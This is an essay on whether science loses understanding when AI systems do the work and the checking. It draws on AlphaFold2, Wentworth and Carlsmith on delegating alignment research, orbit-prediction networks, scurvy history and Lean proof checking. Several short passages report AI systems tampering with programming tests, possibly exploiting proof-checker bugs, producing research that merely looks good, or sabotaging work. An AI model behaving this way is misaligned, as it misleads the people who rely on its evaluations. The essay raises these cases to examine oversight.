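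For example, Dora may notice that one loop of the enzyme is blurred in Emil's results. He can tell her that the loop moves in the crystal, which matters to her because she thinks a drug might bind there. Another crystallographer can look at his data and argue that he is wrong. AlphaFold2 may give the same loop a low confidence score, which is useful, but nobody can explain to her how the network arrived at it.

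The contrast between an open human mind and a closed machine is easy to exaggerate. Koskinen points out that researchers' thinking isn't fully transparent even to themselves, which is one reason they document their work for others to check. A chatbot, unlike AlphaFold2, can also answer questions. If it explained the moving loop correctly, and crystallographers could follow and test the explanation, the community would then understand the loop. Human experts can also leave gaps in understanding. When the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan died in 1920, he left notebooks full of formulas with few proofs, and mathematicians spent decades working out why the formulas held. The important difference is that some living person usually understands an expert's result, while there may be no one who understands an AI's.

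Saying that "the community understands it" can seem to avoid the question of who does. Heidari and Mohseni answer it by drawing on Kenneth Boyd, who thinks a group can understand something even if no single member grasps all of it, because different members grasp different parts and depend on each other. As they note, Boyd also warns that group understanding is empty if no member has to grasp anything. Heidari and Mohseni therefore require that the human members together grasp all the parts, and that the community as a whole can check and contest the result.

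Suppose Dora, Emil and a statistician write a paper on how the enzyme works. Dora understands the chemistry, Emil the structure and the statistician the measurements of reaction speed. If Emil's structure put two parts of the enzyme too far apart for Dora's proposed reaction, one of them would notice, because each knows enough about the other's part to see a conflict. The students on Storey's software team lacked this shared knowledge. If AlphaFold2 replaces Emil, nobody in the group can explain one part of the paper, which may not matter much. If AI systems replace all three, the group can still publish a correct paper, but nobody in it understands any of the parts.

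### Answering for a mistake

Experts are also accountable for their claims. If Emil invents his data, his university can dismiss him and a journal can retract his paper. This gives him a reason to be careful and Dora someone to go to if the structure is wrong. Heidari and Mohseni point out that current AI systems are not bound by professional norms and don't stake their reputations on their claims, and that a profession can't sanction them as it sanctions its members. People can hold the developers to account, but not the systems.

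Perhaps holding the developers to account is enough. Koskinen considers a similar suggestion, that a person and an AI could form one extended agent for which the person takes responsibility. She thinks this fits badly with the usual view of trust in science, since part of the agent would be opaque to the person responsible for it. *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to Koskinen, argues that developers can be epistemically responsible for what an opaque system does, and that research done entirely by humans also leaves some uncertainty about its conclusions.

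The reply is right that full understanding is too much to ask. A restaurant owner has to answer for food poisoning even if she can't tell one bacterium from another, because she could have kept the fridge cold. But she has to know that a warm fridge is dangerous. A researcher who signs off on an AI's result without knowing how it could be wrong can take the blame for an error, but is in a poor position to find it.

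According to the statement on AI use in Heidari and Mohseni's own paper, Claude drafted the reply to the objection that AI systems could be members of the scientific community, using arguments and points supplied by Heidari, who then edited the draft. If the reply is bad, critics will hold Heidari and Mohseni responsible, and the two could not excuse it by saying that Claude wrote the draft.

### When the AI also does the checking

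A more worrying difference is that an AI can take over the checking as well as the work. Emil's structure goes to co-authors, referees and rivals who would like to find a mistake in it. Heidari and Mohseni observe that earlier tools automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole cycle, including the criticism that would otherwise expose its errors. Gutoreva and colleagues similarly argue that older tools changed how people divided up mental work but left them responsible for interpreting and validating the results. An AI, they say, can search, filter, synthesise and present its findings in a single interface, which makes it easy to accept them uncritically.

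The value of a second opinion depends on how independent it is. Suppose 5% of Emil's structures are wrong and a referee misses one error in ten. Then only 0.5% of his structures are wrong and get past the referee. If the referee had the same teacher as Emil and shares most of his blind spots, she might miss eight errors in ten, and 4% would get past. An AI that checks the work of a copy of itself could easily have the same problem.

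Whole schools of human researchers have also shared the same mistakes. A laboratory can also use a differently built AI as the checker, but finding out how far the two systems' errors overlap requires a way of finding errors that doesn't depend on either system. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that an answer at the frontier of research is fragile if nobody can follow how it was reached, and that somebody very skilled has to check it. The post leaves open whether the checker must always be human. For now, human checkers have the advantage that their mistakes are less likely to match the AI's.

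### Understanding that people have already lost

One objection to these worries is that science loses understanding all the time. Few doctors can derive the physics behind the scanners they use, and few researchers could do by hand the calculations their statistical software does. If science has survived these losses, it may survive the next ones too, and the preference for human understanding may just be a preference for how scientists happen to have worked.

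Heidari and Mohseni reply that understanding is a matter of degree, and that no community has ever had all of it. They judge a practice by whether it moves a community towards understanding or away from it. When individuals stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding it required usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers. A doctor who can't explain how a scanner works can ask a physicist. Even the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem followed a strategy that people had designed. But an AI can take over a task and leave no one with the understanding it required.

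This is a good reply, but "usually" leaves room for some bad cases. In 1795 the Royal Navy began giving sailors lemon juice to prevent scurvy. The juice worked, but nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy switched to lime juice, which contained much less of the vitamin, and few people noticed because steamships had made most voyages short. When members of polar expeditions later got scurvy, some doctors concluded that juice was irrelevant and blamed tainted meat.

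So the objection is correct that human science has also relied on results that held in familiar conditions and that nobody could explain. But the lemon juice example also shows the risk. When conditions changed, people could not tell what had gone wrong because they did not know why the juice had worked. With AI, far more of what people rely on could be unexplained in this way, and it could build up faster than anyone can investigate it.

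### If AI became accountable, or provably reliable

Some of these differences depend on what AI systems are like now. Heidari and Mohseni accept that an AI might one day answer for its claims as scientists do, and that it would then be hard to exclude it from the scientific community. Communities decide who belongs and who can be responsible, and they have changed their minds about both before. If an AI did come to answer for its claims, the difference in accountability would disappear. Much of Koskinen's problem would disappear too, because Dora could trust an opaque system that answers for its work much as she trusts an opaque colleague.

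If people could instead confirm, without relying on AI, that AI systems are reliable and pursue the aims people intend, human checks would matter less. Heidari and Mohseni value understanding partly because it lets a community foresee, diagnose and correct failures, and they accept that this reason would then carry less weight. Their other two reasons would carry as much weight as before. They think that understanding is valuable in itself, and that a society can't really govern what it does if it can't contest or correct it.

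Heidari and Mohseni's test of when to delegate depends on whether people can still explain, defend and contest the results, so they do not have to decide whether an AI itself understands anything. AlphaFold2's predictions may be good enough for Dora to use even if it understands nothing. And if it did in some sense understand enzymes but no person did, she and her colleagues would be no better able to explain them.

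Their reply to the objection about membership comes close to settling the question by definition. If science aims at human understanding, as they say, then an AI's understanding doesn't count. Their real support for this is the claim that understanding serves human ends only when humans have it, which isn't true for many ends. A patient with an infection wants an antibiotic that works, and her recovery doesn't depend on whether a chemist, an AI or nobody knows why it does.

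The claim is more plausible when people have to decide something together. Most citizens can't assess an argument in epidemiology, so they too depend on experts. But they can listen to experts who disagree, and some citizens can become experts. If AI systems advised every side and no human could follow the reasoning, people could still vote on the advice, but they could no longer contest it. For someone who doesn't value understanding for its own sake and would willingly leave such decisions to a reliable system, only the practical reason for people to keep understanding remains. That reason weakens as AI improves, provided people can tell that it is improving.

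### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (research on making AI do what people intend), doubts that they will be able to tell. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat sheet of paper, no more than two lines can all be perpendicular to each other. The client doesn't know enough geometry to see this, so she thinks the expert is being difficult.

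Wentworth's argument is roughly this:

1. To hand over intellectual work successfully, a client has to ask for the right thing, choose someone competent and recognise good work.
2. All of this takes some understanding of the field.
3. A client who lacks it will often get bad work without noticing.
4. Trial and error can't correct a failure that nobody notices.
5. So people who don't understand alignment should not expect to solve it by handing it over to AI.

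Wentworth gives the example of someone asking an early language model, such as GPT-3, whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces the kind of text that would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's inner workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides they can trust the answer. But the model wasn't estimating whether people would be happy. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one. He advises learning more about alignment before handing it over to AI, since even partial understanding makes such mistakes easier to catch.

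Wentworth's critics objected that people hand over intellectual work all the time. No one person could do all the thinking that goes into an iPhone or an airliner, and checking work is often easier than doing it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Wentworth answered that such puzzles come with a precise statement of the problem. In practice, a client often doesn't know whether the stated problem is the one they need solved.

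He had another explanation for why delegation so often works. Some clients could have done the work themselves. Others buy something standardised, like a simple will, where experts can tell when another expert is doing badly even if the client can't. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but doctors have at least some idea of what shouldn't work. Wentworth contrasts this with his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid a developer to build an app for tracking his customers. His uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but this didn't help him pick a better developer.

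Hardwig's argument helps explain why patients do well in a standardised field. They depend on a community whose members judge each other's work. A client who doesn't understand the work can also rely on such a community when an AI does it, as long as competent people still judge the results, as they do at CASP. The client lacks this protection when the AI is the only expert left or when the field has no agreed standards. Alignment is close to the second case, because researchers disagree about which existing work is good.

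Some projects don't need experts to judge the result. One critic pointed out that President Kennedy did not have to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Louis XV, with all his money, could not have bought a smallpox vaccine, because nobody had a standard way of telling whether a medicine worked. On this view, an ignorant client can delegate a difficult project if its success is easy to see, somebody can achieve it, and the client can offer a reward that people want and believe they will get.

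Another critic argued that if people can't recognise a good solution to alignment, they won't find one themselves either, so Wentworth's argument counts equally against human research. Wentworth could accept that this is true at any given moment, but he thinks people get better at judging solutions to a problem by working on it. A critic who was more hopeful about delegation agreed that researchers should work on alignment now, partly so they can delegate it well later.

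### Easy to check and hard to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Wentworth about having AI do alignment research, though he too sees evaluation as a central difficulty. He divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. In work that resembles ordinary biology or physics, researchers need judgment to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what it showed, but they can test an interpretation by running another experiment. In philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, they usually have to rely on thinking and arguing. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating science and a weak one of evaluating philosophy, where disagreements persist for centuries.

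Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is optimistic about automating that part. He would then use the automated researchers to improve how people evaluate everything else. For example, they could run large numbers of experiments on whether AI systems that behave well on tasks people can check also behave well on harder ones. A commenter on his essay objected that an AI that has learned to produce good research and one that has learned to produce research that looks good to people may get the same marks on the easier tasks and differ only on the hard ones, which nobody can mark.

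Measuring outcomes helps, but a measure can mislead. AI systems have passed programming tests by tampering with the tests. People found out because the programs didn't work, and software usually fails early enough to be fixed. A flawed plan for controlling a very capable AI might not fail until it was too late to try another.

Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A researcher usually has good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research. Dora doesn't repeat Emil's measurements, because she knows him and knows how crystallographers train. With an AI she has less evidence of this kind, so she has to examine the work itself more closely, and more closely still if the AI might be sabotaging it. Koskinen's distinction between trust and reliance therefore affects how much checking people have to do.

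Another commenter used a case from neuroscience to show that experiments do not remove the need for understanding. He had looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals after releasing them, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. His explanation was that one experiment had measured something else, apparently how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between the cells, which can happen before the cells have reabsorbed it. Carlsmith replied that scientists can test this explanation once someone has suggested it, so an AI could suggest it and people could evaluate it.

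That is true when the AI makes the suggestion. The commenter was worried about what happens when it doesn't. If he asks an AI whether an analysis leaves out anything important, he can usually check an omission it names, but he can't check in the same way that nothing is missing. Dora has the same problem. She can ask Emil to test AlphaFold2's structure against his crystals, but if the enzyme changes shape when the drug binds to it, the structure could match crystals of the enzyme alone and still be the wrong one for her purpose. Someone who understood enzymes might think of this without being told.

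## What is lost when science predicts without explaining

Dora may not care that nobody can explain how AlphaFold2 arrived at her enzyme's shape, since she only wanted the shape. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They say it would not satisfy scientists, who would want to know how it arrived at its predictions. A taxpayer who funds science, or a patient waiting for a treatment, could fairly ask why that matters, and the answer depends on what understanding is for.

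### What counts as progress

Philosophers have approached this by asking what scientific progress is. Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argues that it is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, replies that science makes progress when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than they could before. Bird can accept that explanations matter. He says that understanding something means knowing what causes, processes or laws brought it about, so on his view a new explanation is more knowledge. He and Dellsén disagree most clearly about knowledge that doesn't help anyone explain or predict anything further.

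In 2022 DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. If biologists can know a protein's shape from a reliable prediction, then on Bird's account each predicted shape seems to count as progress. Dellsén would ask what scientists can now explain or predict. He says that collecting raw data sometimes promotes progress without being progress itself, much as extra funding does. Heidari and Mohseni similarly call correct AI results that no one can explain "potential progress".

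Dellsén's definition is more favorable to AI than it first appears, because it includes the words "or predict." He says that someone who can correctly predict changes in the weather from many different barometer readings has some understanding of the weather, even if she can't explain the changes, though one lucky forecast would not be enough. By this standard, Ben has some understanding of pendulums. It is harder to say that Dora understands proteins. She can get a prediction for any sequence, but Dellsén requires scientists to grasp how to predict. Pasting a sequence into a program takes no grasp of proteins, whereas someone reading a barometer at least has to know that falling pressure often means rain.

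In a later chapter, *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén says that progress occurs when research enables relevant members of society to understand something better. The database could meet this condition as soon as biologists could use it to explain something new.

We can't tell from either account how much understanding is worth. But Dellsén is right that a count of correct results leaves something out, and we can ask what people lose when they lack understanding.

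### Three reasons to want it

Heidari and Mohseni gave three reasons for valuing understanding: it is worth having for its own sake, it helps a community foresee and correct failures, and a society needs it to decide together what to do.

*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, casts doubt on the first of these as a reason for public funding. The US National Endowment for the Arts has a budget of about $200 million a year, while the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation together have more than $50 billion. The essay argues that the beauty of understanding is not why society spends 250 times as much on science, and that the public would probably be fine with getting the benefits without understanding.

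This is probably right about most taxpayers, although people can value something highly without wanting to pay taxes for it. A mathematician who spends years on a problem with no practical use isn't making a mistake. But anyone who wants to defend slower research to a patient will need to rely mainly on the other two reasons.

### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists want to know what shape a given chain will take, why it takes that shape and how it gets there. AlphaFold2 answers the first question very well.

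In the 1960s the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain could not find its folded shape by trying every possibility. If a chain had 100 amino acids and each could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying ten trillion of them every second would take about 10²⁷ years, but many proteins of this size fold in less than a second. Something must guide the chain, and researchers have worked out part of the answer from experiments and simulations. AlphaFold2 predicts the positions of the atoms in the finished shape, but not which parts fold first, how long the folding takes or what would make it go wrong.

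How a protein folds matters in cystic fibrosis. The most common mutation removes one of the 1,480 amino acids in a protein that lets chloride pass through the cell membrane. Without it, the protein often folds badly, and the cell destroys most of it before it reaches the membrane. A doctor could not learn this from a perfect picture of the healthy protein. Some of the drugs that now treat the disease help the protein fold.

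According to The Transmitter, AlphaFold offers no explanatory model that a person can reason from, and it replaces the step where understanding would have happened. This is fair about folding but too broad in general, because Dora can use the predicted shape to explain why her enzyme acts on one molecule and not on a slightly larger one. She couldn't have learned how the chain folds from Emil's crystals either, since they also show only the finished shape.

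Any loss is more indirect. People who wanted to predict protein shapes used to have a practical reason to work out how folding happens, because a good enough theory would have given them the shapes. Now that they can get the shapes without the theory, anyone who still wants the theory needs another reason to fund the research, such as understanding cystic fibrosis.

### Orbits without gravity

Nobody has a complete theory of proteins to compare a network with. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied planetary orbits, which physicists have been able to explain with Newton's laws for more than three centuries. They used those laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the planets' next positions, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The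 network had 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

It predicted very well on solar systems it had not seen before, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. The law says that the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The test went like this:

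1. They trained the network further on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each, and on two examples from each of 1,000 more.
2. They had it predict the force at other moments in those 1,000 systems.
3. They used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on the network's predictions.
4. They repeated the search on five different samples of the predictions.

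The program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Vafa and colleagues also tried a very simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar cases it has seen. When they gave it the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law all five times, so the test could be passed. The network behaved as if it had a patchwork of rules for predicting orbits, none of which was gravity.

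They also tried three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and most of the force predictions were poor. This is weak evidence about AI today, because the test covered only five solar systems, the prompt didn't identify the numbers to predict as forces, and newer models have replaced all three.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the main result also depends on how Vafa and colleagues built their network. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated them as unrelated symbols. It had to learn which bins were next to each other in space, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network received.

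With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity matched the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the match with the force rose to about 0.999 and the match with the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, after the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses, and the second kind Newtonian.

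A network that sees only a planet's last two positions can't fit a whole ellipse, so to predict the next position it has to work out the sun's pull or something equivalent. Suppose a planet is circling the sun at a distance of 1, in the study's units. It is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, it would carry straight on to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the sun, so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

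The Keplerian networks predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the networks by accuracy alone would therefore have kept the one that encoded less about gravity.

Liu and colleagues also don't show that a network can give people a law they don't already have. The sun's pull had the same strength in all their simulated systems, so their networks could not have learned how the force depends on the sun's mass. They found the force inside the network by searching for it, and they accept that this method requires people to know in advance what to look for. In a field where nobody has yet discovered the law, a network might contain it without anyone recognising it.

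People who know Newton's law of gravitation can answer questions about situations no one has observed. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the Earth, whose orbit is nearly circular, would drift away and probably never return. You can work this out from the law in a few lines of algebra, but not by extending the ellipse the Earth has followed so far. The Transmitter similarly says that a model like the one Vafa and colleagues trained could never send a rocket to the Moon.

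The essay also claims that predictions barely became more accurate when Newton's theory replaced Ptolemy's ancient system of circles. This leaves out Kepler, whose ellipses had already made predictions much more accurate. The claim better fits the step from Kepler to Newton, which at first added little accuracy but explained orbits, falling apples and tides with a single law.

### Lemons and limes

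Nobody expects the sun to lose half its mass, but conditions on Earth change all the time. They changed for the Royal Navy when it switched from lemons to limes to prevent scurvy, and the full history shows how understanding could and could not have helped.

In 1747 James Lind, a naval surgeon, took twelve sailors with scurvy and tried six treatments, each on two of them. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind had found a treatment that worked, but he thought scurvy came from damp air that blocked perspiration. He recommended heating the juice to concentrate it, so ships could carry it on long voyages. Heating and storage destroyed much of the vitamin C.

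By the time the navy changed from lemons to limes in the 1860s, many people believed that the acid in the juice prevented scurvy. Limes are at least as acidic as lemons, so the harmful change seemed safe to people who had a false explanation rather than none.

A defender of prediction can say that the navy needed a test. If its surgeons had repeated Lind's trial with bottled lime juice, they could have discovered the problem within weeks without knowing anything about vitamins. This objection is strong, and later events partly support it. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, reported that guinea pigs get something like scurvy on a diet of grain. This gave scientists a quick way to compare foods, and by the end of the First World War a group in London had used animals to show that lime juice was much weaker than lemon juice. Chemists did not identify vitamin C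 until the early 1930s, so a good test exposed the mistake before anyone had the full explanation.

But to choose the right test, someone has to suspect what might be wrong. Between 1795 and the 1870s the navy also changed its ships, its food and how it stored food and juice. It could not run a trial for every change. Someone who knew that the juice contained a substance that heat, air and time destroy would have known which changes to worry about. A company or hospital that relies on an AI nobody understands has the same problem as the navy. It can and should keep testing the system, but it has less idea of what to test.

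### Learning from a system nobody can read

An opaque model can still help people understand something. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning from a model is a lack of independent evidence linking it to the thing it is supposed to be about, rather than its complexity or opacity. For example, dermatologists already have evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so a network that is good at telling cancerous moles from harmless ones in photographs can help them understand that relationship better. Another network was said to tell from people's faces whether they were gay. Without independent evidence that facial features are related to sexual orientation, the network may have been picking up hairstyles or the angle of the photograph, and its accuracy alone doesn't help anyone understand sexual orientation.

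Sullivan is right that evidence of this kind matters, but the orbit study suggests it isn't enough. Vafa and colleagues knew their data came from Newton's laws, so the link between the data and gravity could hardly have been better supported. The network still gave them nothing they could have used to work out the law.

In 2022 Mario Krenn and co-authors described three ways AI could contribute to scientific understanding. It could be an instrument that shows people things they could not otherwise observe, a source of ideas, or an agent that understands something new and can explain it to people. In the first two roles, people still have to do the understanding.

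Krenn and Champion describe how much work that can take. In 2017 Krenn's group looked at a design by one of its programs and found a new way to entangle photons, which means linking particles of light so that measuring one tells you something about another. The group usually needed weeks to understand how such a design worked. So they built Theseus, a program that draws each experiment as a simple graph and removes everything the experiment doesn't need. They took the idea from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who says that scientists understand something when they can see the typical consequences of a theory without exact calculations. The group immediately saw why one of Theseus's solutions worked and extended it to more complicated kinds of entanglement.

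Later, Krenn and two physicists used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors. It produced more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than human designs. They could calculate that the designs worked, but after half a year of analysis they still could not understand why.

Part of the difference may be that detectors are harder, but Theseus was also designed to give answers that people could learn from. People can ask for this when they hand work to an AI, if they are willing to give up some speed or performance. Krenn and Champion would also like a "Teacher AI" that explains discoveries and sets exercises to check that people understand them. They had seen no practical effort to build one for science.

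In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart thinks people can gain understanding by using AI. On his account, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their own ends, and deserve credit for acquiring those skills. A radiologist who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays understands them in this sense, even if she can't fully explain how she does it. Stuart doesn't think current AI can have this kind of understanding, because it can't be responsible for what it does. But people can gain it by learning to use AI as a tool, or by working with AI in a group where people take responsibility for the results.

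This fits many laboratories well. Someone who learns over several years which AlphaFold2 predictions to trust, and how to use them to plan experiments, has a real skill. But Stuart also says that any laboratory using AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, which seems too generous. The laboratory may be skilled at getting finished shapes and using them, but this doesn't help it control how a chain folds. This is a problem by Stuart's own standard, that a skill is more developed if it holds up better when the environment changes. The Royal Navy's skill at preventing scurvy did poorly by that standard, since it worked only as long as the juice stayed the same.

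### Control without understanding

James Evans and Eamon Duede observed in *Science* in 2025 that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it. Heidari and Mohseni connect this with the third reason for valuing understanding, which is that people need it to decide together what to do. They think control without understanding is not self-determination.

Suppose a region lets an AI decide when to release water from its dams. The towns flood less often, but after three dry summers, farmers downstream say their wells are failing. The AI may be the cause, or the farmers may be pumping too much. If no one understands how the releases affect the groundwater, neither the farmers nor the towns can show which it is. They can still vote on whether to keep the AI, but that would force them to choose between floods and dry wells. Someone who understood the river might find a release schedule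 that avoided both.

An AI could suggest that schedule too. If the towns and the farmers both trusted the AI and its plan worked for everyone, it would be hard to say what they had lost, so the argument is weakest here. It is much stronger when a plan makes some people worse off, because those people deserve reasons that they, or someone they trust, can examine.

### What it costs to wait

If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, and scientists held it back for five years until they understood it, 50,000 people would die who could have been saved. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. Dentists and surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and for more than a century no one had a good account of how general anaesthetics work. John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. He had tried it because of a mistaken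 theory about uric acid, and scientists still don't fully understand why lithium helps.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that if clinical trials show that a treatment works, doctors can use it while researchers look for the reason, provided that scientists record it as verified but not yet understood. This answer is good but incomplete, and lithium supports it. An effective dose is close to a poisonous one, but doctors learned to keep patients safe by measuring the lithium in their blood, without knowing how it acts on the brain.

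Using what nobody understands can do harm, as the history of anaesthesia shows. In 1848 a fifteen-year-old girl, Hannah Greener, died within minutes of breathing chloroform for an operation on her toenail. For decades doctors disagreed about whether chloroform killed by stopping the breathing or the heart. Two commissions in Hyderabad in the late 1880s blamed the breathing, so doctors who followed their advice watched the wrong thing. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed, in experiments on cats, that a light dose could throw the heart into a fatal rhythm. This history shows that research into how chloroform killed people was worth paying for while surgeons were using it, not that they should have operated without anaesthetics until 1911.

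Heidari and Mohseni concede that their replies don't entirely remove the drawback, because money and time spent explaining a treatment that works can't also go into finding a new one. Whether the explanation is worth pursuing depends on the case. Suppose a treatment saves 10,000 lives a year, and each year there is a 2% chance that a change in conditions will stop it working for five years before anyone notices. Such a failure would lose 50,000 lives, so the expected loss is about 1,000 lives for each year of use (0.02 × 50,000). If a research team could either remove that risk by explaining the treatment or find a new one that saves 500 lives a year, it should work on the explanation. If the new treatment would save 3,000, the team should look for that first, unless understanding has enough value of its own to make up the difference. In practice nobody knows these numbers, and the chance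 of an unnoticed failure is especially hard to estimate when no one understands the treatment.

People also can't use a treatment early if no one has discovered it yet. Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to make the final judgment about what results mean and to understand methods before adopting them. If AI is as good as they assume, these rules will sometimes delay a discovery, and patients may die during the delay. Heidari and Mohseni let researchers skip the work of understanding when the need is extreme, as it might be in a pandemic. But most deaths from disease are from ordinary ones, such as heart disease and cancer, and a year's delay harms those patients just as much.

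## Mathematics: proofs that machines have checked and nobody can follow

No patient's treatment depends on a result in pure mathematics, and a computer can check a proof far more thoroughly than a trial can test a drug. Pure mathematics is therefore a good field in which to ask what is missing when a result is almost certainly correct but nobody can explain it. There has been a real example since November 2026, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, appeared as 17 million lines of computer code with no readable version.

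A small example shows what might be missing from a proof that nobody can follow. A chessboard with two opposite corners cut off has 62 squares, and the puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover it exactly. A computer can try every arrangement and report that none works. A person can notice that each domino covers one black square and one white one, while opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both methods prove that the dominoes can't cover the board, but someone who knows only the computer's result would have to start again for a ten-by-ten board. Anyone who understands the colour argument can see at once that the larger board will fail too, and that cutting off two corners on the same side instead would remove the obstacle.

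### What a proof checker establishes

In formal verification, a program checks that every step of a proof follows from stated rules. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, does this with a small piece of code called the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, and that mathematicians soon took it up. The kernel rejects invalid steps no matter who proposes them, so an AI that guesses wrongly most of the time can still produce a sound proof.

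The kernel can have bugs, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Having several versions matters more when an AI writes the proof, because a system trained to get proofs accepted may find a bug that no honest mathematician would come across. On Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean's users, Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified proofs, other users immediately thought of ways to cheat it.

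A company blog post, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, lists three things the kernel does not cover:

- The author may have added an assumption as an extra axiom. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, rests on three axioms, and a simple command shows whether a proof uses any others.
- The author may have taken a shortcut, such as leaving a placeholder where the proof of some step should be.
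- The formal statement may not say what its title says.

Software can find the first two problems, but somebody has to read the statement. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. One way to write this is that for every number n there is a prime p, larger than n, such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone forgets to write "larger than n", the statement can be proved in one line by taking p = 3. Lean would rightly accept that proof, so a file named after the twin prime conjecture would compile without errors even though the conjecture is still unproved.

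Writing a theorem's formal statement can be harder than writing its formal proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, described on Lean Zulip how volunteers formalised a technical result that Peter Scholze had set them as a challenge. They took six months to formalise eight pages of proof about fairly elementary objects, and over a year to formalise the ten or so lines connecting those objects to Scholze's actual statement. Buzzard says he has always resisted the idea of trusting AI to formalise definitions.

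A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs to read only its statement and the definitions it uses. If the kernel accepts every step of the proof, even millions of lines of badly chosen steps can't make the theorem false. But they can make it very hard to find out why the theorem is true, and the kernel's check doesn't explain it.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued about this in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In outline, their proof runs:

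1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest regions.
2. Every such map must contain at least one of 1,936 particular arrangements of regions.
3. For each arrangement, one can shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then extend the colouring to the original.
4. So the original map needs only four colours after all, which contradicts the first step.

People can easily follow this plan, but not the checking in step 3, which took a computer about 1,200 hours. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning go through it and see that it works, and that nobody could survey this one. He didn't doubt the theorem, but he argued that anyone who accepts it relies on something like an experiment, the running of a machine, and so has changed what "proof" means.

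Georges Gonthier answered part of this in 2005 by checking the whole argument in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. His work removed most of the remaining worry about programming errors, but it didn't help anyone understand why the number is four.

William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, interpreted the controversy in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) as a sign that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had never been about errors. He had learned this from his early work on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers. He proved so many theorems that other mathematicians left the field, and he proved them faster than anyone could absorb the thinking behind them. He came to believe that his colleagues had wanted this thinking more than the answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional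 spaces, he spent much of his time teaching others how he thought about them.

Thurston could do that because he had the understanding to share. In 2026 mathematicians began to receive theorems from AI systems, which might not be able to help people understand them.

### From May to October 2026

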